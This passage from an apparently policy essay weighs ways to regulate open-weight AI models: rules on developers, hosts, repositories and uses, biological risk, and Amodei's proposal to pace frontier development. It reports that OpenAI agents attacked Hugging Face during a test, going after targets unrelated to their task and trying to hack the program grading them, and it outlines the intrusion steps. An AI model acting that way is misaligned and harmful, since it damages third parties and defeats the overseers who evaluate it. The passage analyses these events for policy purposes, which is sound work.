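A rule based on a company's spending would also hold up better as methods change, because spending is a useful measure whether it goes to pre-training, reinforcement learning or something new. Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that companies were reaching the end of progress through ever-larger pre-training, with serious consequences for rules that assume this progress will continue.

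But a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. If the law applied only to companies that spend more than $500 million a year (an invented figure), a company like DeepSeek could well be exempt. Buying all the chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 would probably have cost less than a tenth of that, though DeepSeek had other costs. A lower threshold would cover many ordinary technology companies that pose no special danger.

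Entity-based rules also do not extend a government's reach to companies such as Moonshot. The proposal is a good way to supervise the leading American companies and would make the early warning more reliable, but it would have little effect on the companies that publish similar models later.

### Cloud providers, hosts and repositories

A few large cloud companies own much of the world's AI computing power and rent it out. Pilz and colleagues suggested that these companies identify their customers, watch for suspicious activity and develop ways to quickly shut down a model that is causing harm. Their precedent for cutting off a customer was Amazon's decision to stop hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

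These duties work best against large training runs. A customer who rents thousands of processors for two months is easy to notice, and the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 already requires some foreign data centers to identify their users. A customer who only runs a finished model is much harder to notice. A long simulated attack with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost AISI $1.19, and no limit on rented computing power could single out a customer who spends that little.

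A company that hosts an open model for paying customers processes their requests, so it can monitor those requests as the developer of a closed model does. A law could require large hosts to do this, whoever built the model. Since most customers of the largest models rely on a host, the law would restore monitoring to a large share of ordinary use. It would also apply to American companies that serve Chinese models, so regulators wouldn't need the Chinese developer's help.

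Serious attackers would move to a foreign host with no filters, or run the model themselves. A commenter on Hugging Face's website claimed that GLM-5.2 runs on four Sparks, small desktop computers from Nvidia, so attackers may not need a data center. Even if that setup is too slow for a large attack, smaller models will keep improving.

Repositories such as Hugging Face could check that a new model comes with safety tests, and could delay its publication or remove it. These measures would affect companies that want a trustworthy copy, and could give a regulator some notice of new releases. But people can quickly copy a popular model to other sites, so a repository has the most influence before the first download. Even then, a developer who dislikes its conditions can publish somewhere else.

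Duties on hosts are still worth having because many misusers are careless or unskilled. These duties would make misuse harder without preventing it. Strict rules could also push legitimate users toward running models privately, where nobody monitors them.

### Rules on use

Lawmakers could instead regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. A hospital that uses a model to help with diagnosis would have to show that it works safely, whether the model came from OpenAI or Alibaba. Airbnb's Qwen assistant would have to meet the same consumer-protection standards as one built on Claude. This approach suits open models because the company using the model is often local and easy to identify, even when the developer is foreign and hard to identify.

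Rules on use work mainly because the user has something to lose. A hospital can lose its license, and regulators can fine a bank. A criminal who uses GLM-5.3 to break into a bank is already violating laws against hacking, so another law adds little unless the police can find the attacker.

Rules about how models are used also have trouble with harm that nobody intended. In July 2026 OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had released the more capable of them. A law about use in hospitals and banks would not have applied, but a law about large developers could have covered the incident by setting conditions for dangerous internal tests.

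### What Hugging Face learned from being attacked

That attack is also one of the best-documented examples of defenders using an open-weight model. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset. The attacker ran its own code on one machine by exploiting two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data, one in a loader that runs code supplied with a dataset and the other in a configuration file. It then gained wider control of that machine, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

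Hugging Face noticed the attack because a language model that sorts its security alerts flagged a suspicious combination of signals. The company then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker had done. It first sent the material to closed models through their developers' services, but the requests were full of real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

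Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to help reconstruct the timeline, find which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

When Hugging Face published this account on July 16, it didn't know which model had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI said several of its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) pointed out how odd it was that an American model attacked an American company and the company defended itself with a Chinese one.

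The case weakens the argument that closed models are safe because their developers control them. It is also good evidence that a weaker model can help against a stronger one, at least in investigating an attack afterward. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it only had to understand an attack, not carry one out.

The case is weaker evidence that defenders need open models specifically. OpenAI or Anthropic could solve the problem with the safeguards by giving verified investigators a less restricted model. But investigators would still have to send credentials outside the company, and they might have to wait for approval during an attack. Hugging Face benefits from the popularity of open models, but its advice was fairly modest. It told other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines, and said the experience was "not an argument against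 safety measures on hosted models".

Much of the repair had little to do with AI. Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses, replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and made sure urgent alerts reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. These measures will help against any attacker, whichever model it uses.

### Where defence is weakest

Defenders have fewer options against biological threats. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in a day, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance* reports Amodei's view that a sufficiently capable model could help weaponize a virus quickly, while defences would take years even in the best case. Pilz and colleagues also doubted that a very capable model could always find a cure for something a weaker one had helped design.

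If Amodei is right about the time needed, an adaptation buffer of six to ten months is far too short to build new medical defences from scratch. It could be long enough to tighten control of physical materials. Anyone making a pathogen needs laboratory equipment and may need synthetic DNA, and sellers can screen customers without knowing which model, if any, they used. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) called for investment in resilience against biological and cyber attacks "wherever the capability originates", which includes attacks that use other companies' open models.

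Limits on open release are therefore most justified in biology, where a delay protects people who have few other defences. Relying on stronger defences is easier to justify for hacking, although this assumes that somebody will help the organizations that can't improve their own.

### Would slowing the leaders help?

A government could also try to gain more time to prepare by slowing the leading developers. Amodei called for this in September because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

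In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also delayed Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that over 100 employees were moving to safety work.

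The effect on open models depends on how much their developers rely on the leaders. Suppose open models trail by 120 days, and a wait delays the leaders' next models by its full length. If the followers are independent, they keep going at the same speed. A 60-day wait cuts the lead to 60 days, and a 90-day wait cuts it to 30. If followers learn from the leaders' outputs, part of the delay passes on to them:

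new lead = 120 − (1 − d) × wait

where d is the share of the delay that passes on.

| Share of the delay passed on (d) | Lead after a 60-day wait | Lead after a 90-day wait | Delay to the open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 days | 30 days | None |
| 50% | 90 days | 75 days | 30 or 45 days |
| 100% | 120 days | 120 days | 60 or 90 days |

If followers work independently of the leading developers, a slowdown by the leaders would not change when the public gets the open model. The closed model would come out closer to that date, leaving less time to prepare for misuse. If followers depend fully on the leaders, a slowdown would delay the new ability for everyone and leave the preparation time unchanged.

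If the delay doesn't slow the followers at all, two 60-day waits eliminate the 120-day lead, and two 90-day waits put the followers 60 days ahead, assuming they can keep the same speed with nobody to follow. If the followers are slowed by half the delay, it takes four 60-day waits to eliminate the lead. The lag is probably longer in unfamiliar and practical work, at six to ten months, so a single wait would still leave a lead of roughly three to eight months there.

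These figures exaggerate how much Amodei's proposal would shrink the lead. The wait would restrict only one use of a new model, and engineers could keep working with older ones, so the next model might arrive less than 60 days late. Anthropic's six-week delay affects the lead even less, because OpenAI or Google can release something better in the meantime. Amodei mainly wants companies to use the time to study their models and make them safer, which they could do even as the lead shrank.

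### How Amodei would deal with China

Amodei doesn't assume that Chinese companies will slow down voluntarily. In his November essay, he rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He recommends seeking coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Amodei as saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

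He had said more about open models in a statement Anthropic published in July. He argued that without American chips, China can't build more powerful models than the United States, and that limiting the chips would also hamper models that American law can't reach. He wanted the government to stop distillation, which he thought could bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. He told critics that he had never called for a ban on open weights.

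If the government stops distillation, Chinese developers should fall further behind, but they would also become more independent, so less of any later delay would pass on to them. In the formula, the 120-day lead would grow while d fell. If the lead grew to 180 days and d fell from 100% to zero, a 90-day wait would leave a lead of 90 days, compared with 120 if distillation had continued. Stopping distillation would still help if it added more to the lead than the waits took away, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to say whether it would.

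Chinese reactions suggest that voluntary cooperation would be hard. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times article carried by People's Daily, an expert called Amodei's September remarks "hostile" and "groundless". Anthropic does have a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

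Some people who build the models also see little point in slowing down alone. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his specialized work within a year. Liu wrote that if he held up his company's training, other companies' models would advance anyway and still end his career. He wants everyone to have cheap, open access to the best AI, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He is only one researcher, but an American slowdown combined with tighter chip controls is unlikely to persuade people who think as he does to slow down too.

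Pilz and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in 2023, writing that a coordinated pause probably works only while few developers have the dangerous ability, and that a long pause would require global coordination and strict oversight of computing power. American companies can wait briefly without either, as long as their lead lasts. A longer or repeated wait would work only if Chinese developers also waited or controls were strong enough to keep them behind.
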